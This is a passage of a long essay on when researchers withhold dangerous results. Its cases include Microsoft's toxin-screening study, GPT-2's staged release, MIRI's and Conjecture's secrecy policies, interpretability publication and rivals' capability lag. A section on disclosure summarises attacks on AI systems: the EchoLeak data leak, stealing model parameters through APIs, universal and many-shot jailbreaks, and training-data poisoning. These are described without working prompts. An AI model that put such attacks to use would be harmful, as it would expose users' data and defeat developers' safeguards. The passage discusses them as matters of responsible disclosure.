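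The journal *Science* rejected the group's first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since the group had kept it vague to stop malicious people from reproducing it. The botulinum papers had a similar defect, and their main conclusion went uncorrected until other laboratories could test the toxin.

The group restored much of the missing information and offered the rest through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. *Science* accepted this and published *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) on 2 October. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author and the technical lead at IBBIS, said on the podcast that the data had also made the warning more persuasive. Many researchers had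 read earlier papers about the biological risks of AI that contained hardly any data.

### How managed access works

Researchers who want managed access to the Microsoft data must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access, and successful applicants sign agreements that require confidentiality, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

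Alexanian described three tiers of restricted material. The first contains the altered protein sequences, the second adds a record of which ones the screening software caught, and the third contains the code used in the study. The group compared each item with what people could already find or make, and restricted it only if it might make harm easier. Because the underlying tools are public, an expert could probably rebuild much of the withheld material, so the restrictions mainly hinder people who lack that skill.

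Alexanian said that most scientists with a recognisable employer and a reason for asking should be able to get access. IBBIS sends anyone it refuses a list of its reasons, and the applicant can reply. Rummel and Johnson had no such procedure in 2013, when a scientist in their own field decided on their requests.

IBBIS is close to the third party that Keim proposed, but it is not fully independent of the study, because Alexanian helped write the paper and Microsoft has endowed the access programme. Still, IBBIS probably has less reason than a laboratory would to turn away the laboratory's competitors.

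The restrictions can end once the risks have subsided, but Microsoft gave no date. The endowment is meant to fund the programme permanently, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Arnon's team set a clearer condition, the existence of an antitoxin, but prevented others from doing the tests that would have shown it was already met. In Microsoft's case, approved outsiders can examine the evidence themselves.

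IBBIS does not appear to have published figures on how many people have applied for access, how many it has refused or how long decisions take. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether honest researchers can get access in practice. Approving more people would make a leak more likely. If 50 people had access and each had a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. Tiered access reduces this risk if the committee gives the most sensitive material to fewer people.

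*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI models trained on biological data. The system would sort models into four levels of risk and release only those in the lowest level to everyone. Developers could let people use a riskier model over the internet without giving them a copy. They could then watch for misuse and keep safeguards in place, whereas anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Carter and Butchello also want clear and fair rules, so that researchers with unusual careers or employers are not shut out. They recommend that funders provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. Many university laboratories would need such help, since few could afford a permanent endowment like Microsoft's.

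Some experts thought the Microsoft study addressed only part of the problem. eWeek reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, criticised its focus for overlooking state weapons programmes, and that the biosecurity expert Jaime Yassif wanted protections that apply before anyone orders DNA. Some DNA suppliers do not screen orders at all, so better software cannot stop anyone who buys from them. James Diggans, who co-wrote the study and runs biosecurity policy at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, pointed out that the design tools it tested were already two years old when the paper appeared. He wants researchers to repeat the exercise every six months.

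## GPT-2 and the student who did not release a copy

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research laboratory, withheld an AI model called GPT-2 because it feared that people would misuse it. The model wrote unusually coherent text for its time. OpenAI released it in steps over nine months, a practice known as staged release. Meanwhile, other people built their own versions and had to decide whether to publish them.

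### Four models in nine months

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a text. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the training data and more than ten times the parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Anyone who knew the earlier work therefore mainly needed computing power and a large collection of text to reproduce GPT-2.

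OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. On 14 February it published a paper and the smallest version, but kept back the three larger ones, the training code and the dataset. It worried that people would use the largest to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. The company called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

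OpenAI had no four-step plan at this point. It announced one in May, saying it would study how people used each version before releasing the next.

| 2019 | Parameters | Readers' credibility score, out of 10 | Released at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given | research paper |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | sample texts from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | first report, a model contract for sharing |
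| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | a better detector |

Four research institutions got early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Under the contract summarised in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), partners had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Nobody had publicly released a model of the largest size when OpenAI reported on its progress in August. Stability AI had less success limiting access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the company first let people use the model only on its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

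Many academics said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, took the decision more seriously. He estimated that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to make a copy, and that the rented computing would cost about $50,000, or twice that with trial and error. The delay would give people time to prepare. But a foreign government that wanted to influence an election could easily find $100,000, while many of the people trying to stop it could not. Howard did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

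### Leahy's copy

On 6 June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a copy of the largest version of GPT-2. He had never worked with this kind of model before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated spending about 200 hours and between €600 and €800. Google lent him the most expensive thing he needed, a machine more powerful than OpenAI's, through a research programme, and did not ask him for formal qualifications.

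Leahy said he would release the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had already published his code and a smaller version of the model, which was slightly larger than the one OpenAI released in May. He also wrote a long essay defending his plan and asked readers to argue with it. In it he argued, among other things, that the technology might push people to deal better with misinformation online.

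Three OpenAI employees talked to Leahy for about an hour. They explained what they thought the dangers were and how much the company had debated them. He was grateful for their respect but still wasn't convinced. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, about a broader question than the danger of GPT-2.

The argument was that someone will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers need accepted habits of caution before then. If people who delay a release risk ridicule or losing credit to a faster rival, everyone has a reason to be less careful. Researchers should therefore respect one another's safety concerns even when those concerns later prove mistaken. On 13 June, Leahy announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not release the model. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

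### A mostly symbolic decision

By then Leahy also knew that his copy was poor. In *Addendum*, published the same day, he compared it with GPT-2 on three standard tests, with help from OpenAI. Researchers usually score such tests by perplexity. If a model gives the correct words in a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

This is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so a lower score is better. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's copy scored 109. On the other two, GPT-2 scored 19 and 37, and the copy scored 44 and 202. Leahy thought his model probably had less potential for misuse than the smallest version of GPT-2, which had been public since February. His earlier tests had been misleading, partly because he had let test material into the training data.

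The student still saw some risk in releasing his copy. He believed he had found its faults and that they were easy to fix, so someone might save a lot of computing by starting from it. Releasing it would also have undermined his message. But he told one reader that the copy's failure had at first made him think he might as well publish, and that his decision to withhold it was "mostly symbolic", a signal of good faith.

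People argued online about what such a signal was worth. One critic thought Leahy had given up nothing of value and that holding the model back let him feel part of history, and suspected he had listened because important people took him seriously. A defender replied that Leahy's hour with OpenAI, the most prestigious of his contacts, had not changed his mind. The defender was pleased that someone who disagreed with OpenAI had chosen not to overrule it alone, and so had avoided the unilateralist's curse. Another commenter thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before setting a public deadline. That might have been more courteous, but Shlegeris said he would not have contacted Leahy if Leahy had not gone public.

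Symbolic restraint can help establish a norm, since people may agree to one more readily when little is at stake. But it is weak evidence that the norm will hold later, when more is at stake. Leahy would have gained little by publishing a bad copy, whereas a researcher who withheld a good one would give up real credit. Two students in the United States soon had a good copy, and they published it.

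### The Brown University version

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and trained it on web pages collected much as OpenAI had described. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, valued the computing at about $50,000, as Howard had predicted, though Google provided it free. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests.

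They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy. If two newcomers could copy it, so could a great many other people, and withholding it was pointless. They also thought that large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, so a release would help defenders.

They were right that many groups could copy GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five that had done so, and any one of them could have made its copy public. But most spammers could not have trained such a model, even with free computing, so they could use one only after somebody else had published the weights. Because GPT-2 was easy to replicate, withholding it would not work for long, but it might still have kept the model from unskilled people in the meantime.

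Their argument about detection was weaker. Solaiman and colleagues got better results from a detector built on RoBERTa, a public model that does not generate text, than from one built on a version of GPT-2 of equivalent capacity. The detector needed samples of GPT-2's writing to learn from, but OpenAI had published those in May. Defenders could therefore do much of their work without the model. They still needed it to study versions that an attacker had trained further on particular material, which are harder to detect. OpenAI's partners had access to the model for this research.

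The Brown group tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions but never got through. OpenAI complained that it could rarely find out how far other groups had got in copying the model. Better contact might have led to a conversation like Leahy's, though the Brown students already had a working model and a considered argument for releasing it.

OpenAI's decision caused a delay of about six months, from the February announcement to the Brown release. If Leahy's copy had been as good as GPT-2, his restraint would have accounted for at most two of those months. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway and released the full model in November. Larger models were public by then, but the company wanted to give an example of a complete staged release.

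### Misuse and defence during the delay

OpenAI monitored websites and forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written the code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the early talk to press coverage of the announcement, and such talk had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

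GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of the four partners, trained it further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

Withholding the largest model probably does not explain why so little misuse occurred. From August, anyone could download the 774-million-parameter version, which readers found almost as credible, and soon afterwards they could also download the Brown model. In November, OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse.

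The company used the delay to work on detection, with limited success. Its November detector identified text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a practical system would need 99.9% or more. If 1% of the posts on a website were machine-written, and the detector were wrong about 5% of both human and machine posts, it would correctly flag 95 out of 10,000 posts and wrongly flag 495. People would have written about five of every six flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, they would have written about one in eleven. Further training also made GPT-2's text harder to detect. When OpenAI trained the model on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier detector fell to 76%.

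The delay had more effect on the debate about publication. Hugging Face, a software company, and the team behind Grover also held back their larger models, and OpenAI began a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and other organisations. These gains were modest but close to what OpenAI had said in February that it wanted.

### Clark's second thoughts

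Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI employees who had spoken to Leahy, reconsidered the decision five years later, while at the AI company Anthropic. In *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), an issue of his newsletter, he wrote that every misuse OpenAI listed had since happened, but mostly with much better models released much later. The effects also seemed smaller than he had expected. The most disruptive use was probably churning out low-quality text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

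Clark thinks his team went wrong by asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Few organisations had OpenAI's skill. Misuse became common only when companies offered language models through interfaces that anyone could use. He also regrets that OpenAI did not run an experiment to support each of its warnings.

Clark suspects that the slow release provoked more copies than an ordinary one would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown students said they built their model because OpenAI had not released its own. Grover, another of his examples, fits less well, since its creators were also cautious about releasing it. Publishing GPT-2 in February would have led to fewer copies, since people would not have needed them, but everyone would have had the original nine months sooner. Provoking rivals can shorten a delay, but the result can be worse than immediate publication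 only if it also draws in people who would otherwise have ignored the model.

His other objection is that the cost of training fell quickly. Clark cites an estimate of $50,000 for training GPT-2 in 2019 and calculates that it would have cost about $250 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the price of a "GPT-2 class" model at around $20, without giving its size. On Clark's figures, the cost fell 200-fold in five years, halving about every eight months. At that rate, it more than halved during the nine months of the staged release and would have dropped below $1,000 by late 2022. Even if every group had kept its copy private, hobbyists could have trained their own within four years.

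### EleutherAI

In July 2020, 13 months after deciding not to release his copy of GPT-2, Leahy founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao to openly reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor. The group began on the chat service Discord, and Leahy told VentureBeat that it had started as "something of a joke".

EleutherAI's founders wanted people outside a few companies to be able to study large models and their dangers. This was consistent with what Leahy wrote in 2019, since he had asked researchers to take their time, not to keep models closed for good. Still, a norm of respecting other laboratories' caution was unlikely to spread far when one of its best-known supporters was trying to copy OpenAI's next model. EleutherAI published the Pile, a large collection of training text, and language models including GPT-Neo and GPT-J before Leahy left to run Conjecture, an AI company with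 a formal secrecy policy.

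## What AI researchers hold back about capabilities and attacks

MIRI, the non-profit for which Katja Grace had studied Szilard's campaign, began keeping most of its research private almost four years before Connor Leahy's company Conjecture adopted a secrecy policy in 2022. Both groups wanted to make advanced AI safe but feared that their work would also help people build it sooner.

### MIRI closes its research

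Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018). MIRI would keep results inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected publication to have a particular benefit for safety. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that developers use to train modern AI models. It hoped the alternative would produce systems people could understand from the start.

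Soares could not predict whether work on a theory of safe AI would speed up AI. The theory might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding error in a calculation by carrying an upper and a lower bound. This makes the answer more trustworthy but no faster to compute, so publishing the method does no harm. Or the theory might resemble probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph but which the inventors of machine learning relied on. In that case, its dangerous uses might take five or ten years to appear, so Soares wanted long delays before publication.

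He also argued that secrecy helped MIRI's researchers think. Some had noticed themselves avoiding ideas they had not yet checked for dangers. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues and worry about its dangers only if they wanted to publish it. This reason for withholding is unusual because it would apply even if every idea proved harmless.

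Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from outside scientists, and other safety researchers would lose ideas they could have built on. The longer a result stayed private, the more likely someone else was to waste effort rediscovering it. He still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment would at least generate data about its consequences.

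Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. MIRI also continued to keep most of its other research private. By the time of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, policy and communications had become higher priorities than research.

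Ambitious research often fails in the open too, so the failure does not show that secrecy was a mistake. But MIRI had given up most outside criticism, which might have exposed a flaw in the theory sooner. The policy also produced little of the data Clark wanted. Outsiders cannot tell whether the withheld ideas were dangerous or whether others have since found them, so they cannot say how much delay MIRI gained. The delay probably mattered little, because AI advanced rapidly through the methods MIRI was trying to replace.

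Secrecy also made it hard for donors to judge MIRI. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader asked it to list its projects and, for any too dangerous to describe, to give at least the hours spent on them. Duncan Sabien, an employee, replied that people overestimated how much MIRI withheld for fear of speeding up AI, and that this fear was not why it hadn't published a full list. Speaking only for himself, he said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He was much prouder of MIRI's work on the theory of agents, whose ideas other researchers had taken up. They could do so because MIRI had published much of that work.

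### Conjecture's rules

In its announcement, MIRI explained why it kept research private but said little about how. Conjecture published detailed rules. Its *Information Hazard Policy* covers ideas that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The policy classes every project as secret (named individuals may know about it), private (selected groups may know about it) or public (staff may discuss it with anyone). New projects that might plausibly make AI more capable should start as secret.

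The company limited access even among its own staff because every extra person makes a leak more likely. It calculated that if 30 people each had a 95% chance of keeping a secret, there was only a 21% chance that all of them would keep it. Each secret or private project therefore has a list of who knows about it, and staff should discuss it aloud instead of in writing where possible. Anyone, including senior managers, who leaks on purpose loses their job. Leahy, as coordinator, has access to every project.

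Conjecture told its staff that, if asked, they should admit they followed a policy of withholding some information and explain why. This hinted that secret projects existed, but only vaguely, because staff were not supposed to reveal what the projects were about or even how many there were.

The rules make it much easier to close a project than to open one. Members can release private information only if they all agree and trusted people outside the company strongly support the release. This prevents the unilateralist's curse but creates the opposite problem, because the most cautious member can keep a harmless result private. If 20 members each had a 95% chance of approving a harmless release, and judged independently, all 20 would approve only 36% of the time.

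Readers of the policy noticed other problems. One warned that a busy coordinator could delay a project by months by being slow to say who could join it. Conjecture recognised that keeping secrets is hard on employees whose friends are mostly colleagues, and two staff members volunteered as confidants. It also saw this as a security problem, since lonely or stressed people are more likely to talk. Another reader asked for a report after six months on how the policy was working, but pointed out that the report might itself reveal something.

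Anthropic was less restrictive. It said it considered no research area automatically safe to publish, weighed each release's benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviewed difficult cases.

### Publishing research on how models work

The most detailed argument about what to withhold concerned interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Researchers hope to use it to check whether a model is deceiving people, but an engineer who understands why a model works may also see how to improve it.

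In December 2022, a paper on a model design called H3 gave AI researchers a real case to discuss. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, H3's designers credited Anthropic's published interpretability research as an inspiration, and so did the designers of a successor called Hyena. Most language models compare every word in a text with every other word, so the computing required for a text of length N grows as N². For H3 it grows roughly as N log N. Going from 1,000 words to 10,000 would multiply that part of the work by 100 in the ordinary design, but by only about 13 in H3.

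The case prompted Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan to propose a compromise in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023). Researchers would publish most work widely, but first show anything likely to make AI more capable to a few trusted people and organisations. Hobbhahn and Chan thought very few past advances in AI had come from interpretability. They warned that this might only mean the field was still too weak to help anyone, since tools good enough to make models safe would probably be good enough to improve them.

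Chan later wrote that neither H3 nor any similar case he knew of had led to a lasting improvement in leading models. He did not conclude that everything was safe to publish, because lasting improvements are rare and a single one could matter a great deal. If 20 interpretability papers had produced none, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, since at that rate 20 papers would produce no lasting improvement about one time in 20.

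In *If Interpretability Research Goes Well, It May Get Dangerous* (2023), Soares wanted interpretability researchers to prepare for secrecy. He guessed that the field was not yet close to a dangerous insight, and that closing it immediately would slow its growth. But he expected it to start finding major improvements to AI before it could make AI safe, and thought it would have to become private before then. He proposed a network of researchers across organisations who would share freely and promise not to use what they learned to advance AI. He also thought it much more important to stop people publishing research whose only purpose was to make AI more capable.

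The best reason to start building such a network early is that it takes time. Lucius, another contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's collection of opinions, wanted vetting and confidentiality agreements in place before anyone urgently needed them. The 2012 bird flu dispute supports his view, because the US government had no system for sharing the sensitive details when it asked journals to remove them.

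Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, strongly opposed secrecy. He wanted a large field that included ordinary academics, and thought that worrying about every indirect effect would paralyse it. He accepted that researchers should consider whether a result would directly help someone build a more capable model, but he thought that if publishing the work would do harm, they should usually have chosen a different project. Stephen Casper made a similar point, and added that many interpretability methods make models slightly worse at their tasks, which makes those methods safer to publish.

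In a reply to Soares, one writer argued that secrecy might do more harm than its supporters expected. A small closed group might find one great insight if that were all the field needed, but interpretability also produces software, which improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. The writer would accept AI advancing six months faster over five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

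Commenters also disagreed about whether a finding equally useful to capabilities and safety research would advance one more than the other. One expected it to speed up capabilities more, because many more people work on them and the problems are easier. Another answered that if there are already many ways to improve AI, one more may add little, whereas a single good idea could transform safety research. Both could be right about different findings, which is a reason to judge each finding individually.

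In 2023 the evidence favoured publishing most interpretability research, because its benefits depended on wide participation and people could point to few lasting harms. Since then interpretability has moved closer to model training. In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire announced in *Intentional Design* that it would use interpretability methods to guide what models learn, beginning with work on reducing their false statements. A model that makes fewer false statements is safer but also more useful and easier to sell, so a rule that separates safety results from capability results would be hard to apply to this work.

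### How long a capability lead lasts

Almost none of what MIRI and Conjecture withheld has become public, so nobody can tell when others rediscover it. AI companies' commercial secrets are easier to track, because a rival's product shows roughly when the rival caught up.

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish its training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. But it announced that the model improved with more reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and with more time to think, so rivals knew which approach to try. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's release, DeepSeek published the weights of the finished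 model, R1, and a paper on how it was trained. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced a similar model the same day.

OpenAI probably had the idea much earlier. In November 2023, Reuters reported on a promising internal project called Q*. It later reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, which led to o1. If this was the same line of research, the idea stayed secret for at least ten months before o1's release and only four months after it. Google's quantum circuits followed a similar pattern. The comparison is rough, because R1 also depended on progress that DeepSeek had made for other reasons.

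More recent estimates cover many models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match the scores of earlier closed models. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The research group Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. It had earlier estimated an average of three months in *Open weights vs closed weights models*.

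*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of about four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, and its questions may end up in the training data, so the private figure is probably closer to the real difference in ability. Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* also includes an estimate for cybersecurity, from October 2026.

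| What is compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight models on private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Open-weight models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

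These figures measure how well secrecy protects a company's product, not how long a researcher could keep a dangerous idea from others. The companies sell access to their models, so rivals can study how the models behave, and every release shows that the result is possible. The figures also count from the release, although the company may have had the method for months by then. And a rival can match a score with a different method, or know the method but lack the computing power to use it.

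The lag could therefore be too short or too long for a particular idea. A researcher who told nobody would give rivals fewer clues than a company that advertises its results. But closed competitors may have the idea long before it appears in a model that anyone can download. The figures are most useful for estimating when a capability will reach people who could not have trained the model themselves, and the capability may already be dangerous by then. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each.

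### Copying a rival's model

If rivals lag by only a few months, they might soon be coming up with the same ideas themselves, or they might be copying. One way to copy is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It lets a company acquire some of the stronger model's abilities without learning how its makers produced them. Because the abilities leak through the product, this can happen even if every employee keeps the secret.

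DeepSeek's case shows how hard it is to tell copying from independent rediscovery. In January 2025 Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on independently finding some of the core ideas behind o1. The same week, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. Both statements can be true, since a company might discover the training method itself and still use a rival's outputs to improve its model. DeepSeek later said that it had not trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning, though R1's underlying model had learned from web pages that may have contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

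The constant-rate model shows why the lag alone is not enough to determine how much withholding delays rivals. If rivals take four months on average to catch up, their combined rate is three times a year. If half of that rate comes from copying, stopping all copying would double the average lag to eight months. If only a tenth comes from copying, stopping it would add less than two weeks.

American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026, which provided a rough test of whether Chinese progress depended on copying. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Chinese companies then released little of note for two months, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google brought out new models. Critics concluded that the Chinese companies had depended on copying. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and closed much of the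 gap, She Zongming took it as the clearest evidence against the critics. Moonshot had credited the success of the previous version, K3, to its own innovations in model design.

K3.1 Pro shows that Moonshot could still improve its models after the defences were in place. But Moonshot may have trained the new model partly on outputs it collected earlier, and the defences may not have worked well. Original design work also doesn't rule out distillation, and Moonshot has an obvious interest in denying it.

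### Flaws that a company can fix

Researchers who find a way to attack an AI system have a more obvious first audience than those with a capability idea, because they can tell the company that runs the system. If the company can fix the flaw, the researchers can follow the usual practice of coordinated disclosure.

In January 2025 the security firm Aim told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could expose users' private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim published its findings in June. Aim waited about five months to publish, longer than the 90 days many researchers allow, but nobody is known to have used the flaw in that time, and Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

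In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found that outsiders could recover a small part of some commercial models through the companies' ordinary services. They told every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant of the attack worked on them too. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder, and the team published its method on 11 March 2024. At OpenAI's request, it left out one number, the size of a component of GPT-3.5.

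Three days later, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta published *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They had independently found much the same weakness, and their paper included an estimate of the number OpenAI wanted withheld. By then, the warning from Carlini's team had already given the companies time to respond. The companies would have had less time if the team had published without warning them, or had warned them a month later. Duplicate discoveries like this one are a familiar problem in software security too.

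### Weaknesses that many models share

Other attacks exploit something most language models share, such as the way developers train them to refuse harmful requests. A company cannot fix such a weakness in other companies' models, and often cannot fully fix it in its own.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues showed that an attack developed on open models also worked on commercial ones. They told the affected companies before publishing the full method and code. The researchers argued that the method was simple, that others had already published similar ones, and that any determined team would find it. The companies blocked the examples in the paper but had no general remedy. A longer embargo would have given them more time to look for one, but it would have had no obvious end date.

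Anthropic made a similar choice in April 2024, when it published *Many-shot jailbreaking*, about a weakness that grew as models became able to read longer texts. Before publishing, it briefed other developers and put some protections into its own models. It published because it wanted more people working on a solution and thought others would soon find the weakness if they hadn't already. Researchers had already studied milder forms of it. Anthropic also wanted developers to get used to sharing such findings with one another, which would help most when a weakness affects all of them.

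In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that corrupting a large model's training data might take far fewer harmful documents than researchers had assumed. Anthropic acknowledged that the finding might encourage people to try. It published because developers can inspect their data and test the finished model after an attacker has acted, but will do so only if they take the threat seriously. This argument is reasonable, though weaker for models that people have already downloaded.

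Researchers at Italy's Icaro Lab withheld more when they reported a weakness in November 2025 that affected models from nine companies, some much more than others. They described the general approach and gave success rates for 25 models, but kept back the prompts that had worked and printed only a harmless example. They said they had told all the companies before publishing and offered them the data, and that only Anthropic had replied by then.

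Withholding the prompts stopped people from copying them, but the published description had already revealed the idea. Withholding them also made the success rates harder for other researchers to check, a problem the lab could reduce with managed access like that used for Microsoft's toxin data.

Telling nine companies about a weakness is also slow for a small team. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and a shared channel that would pass each report to every developer it might concern. With such a channel, the Icaro researchers would not have had to contact each company separately, but it could not have made the companies reply. It also could not protect people who run downloaded models, because developers cannot repair those remotely the way Microsoft repaired Copilot.

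## How often withheld results were found again, and how soon

Enough is known about what later happened to at least 18 withheld results to compare them. In the table, "individual" means that researchers chose to withhold the result themselves, sometimes at someone's request. "Company" and "state" mean that an employer or a government decided on the secrecy or strongly influenced it. Times are counted from when the holders had the result or first kept it out of print.

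| Withheld result | Who withheld it | Kept mainly from | Time until others had it | How the secret ended | Use of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction, 1934 | Szilard (individual) | everyone outside the Admiralty | same year | Landau had the same idea | none |
| Neutrons from fission, March 1939 | Columbia physicists (individual) | Germany | no delay | Joliot's team published first | none |
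| Reactor calculations, February 1940 | Szilard (individual) | Germany | little or no delay | Heisenberg reached similar conclusions | none |
| Neutron absorption in uranium, April 1940 | Anderson (individual) | Germany | under 9 months | German physicists took their own measurements | none known |
| Neutron absorption in carbon, spring 1940 | Fermi and Anderson (individual) | Germany | at least 22 months | Germany gave up on graphite without an accurate figure | American reactor work |
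| Route to plutonium, May 1940 | Turner (individual) | Germany | about 2 months | Weizsäcker had much the same idea | none |
| Public-key encryption, 1970 | GCHQ (state) | the public | over 6 years | academics rediscovered it | little |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | IBM and the NSA (company and state) | foreign governments and the public | 14 to 16 years | academics rediscovered it | perhaps intelligence |
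| Domain-name flaw, March 2008 | Kaminsky (individual) | attackers | 16 weeks | a correct guess after the announcement, then a leak | companies prepared fixes |
| Details of two bird flu viruses, December 2011 | the authors and journals (individual) | the public | 5 to 6 months | the authors published | a US review policy |
| Botulinum toxin gene, October 2013 | Arnon's team (individual) | the public | 14 months | government scientists published it after the team shared the strain | tests of the antitoxin |
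| Largest GPT-2 model, February 2019 | OpenAI (company) | the public | 6 months | students released their own version | detection tools, debate on norms |
| Toxin variants that pass DNA screening, October 2023 | Microsoft's team (company) | the public | 14 months | the team published, but still restricts some data | better screening |
| Size of a part of GPT-3.5, March 2024 | Carlini's team (individual) | the public | 3 days | another team published an estimate | none |
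| Training method of o1, September 2024 | OpenAI (company) | rivals | 130 days | DeepSeek published a method of its own | commercial lead |
| EchoLeak flaw, January 2025 | Aim (company) | attackers | 5 months | Aim published | Microsoft fixed the flaw |
| Quantum attack circuits, June 2025 | Google (company) | attackers | 12 months | Schrottenloher published similar circuits | little |
| Dirty Frag flaws, April 2026 | Kim (individual) | attackers | about 1 week | an outsider read the public fix | fixes written but not yet distributed |

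The halts in biology are excluded here because they left no result for others to find. MIRI's and Conjecture's private research is also excluded, because outsiders don't know what it contains.

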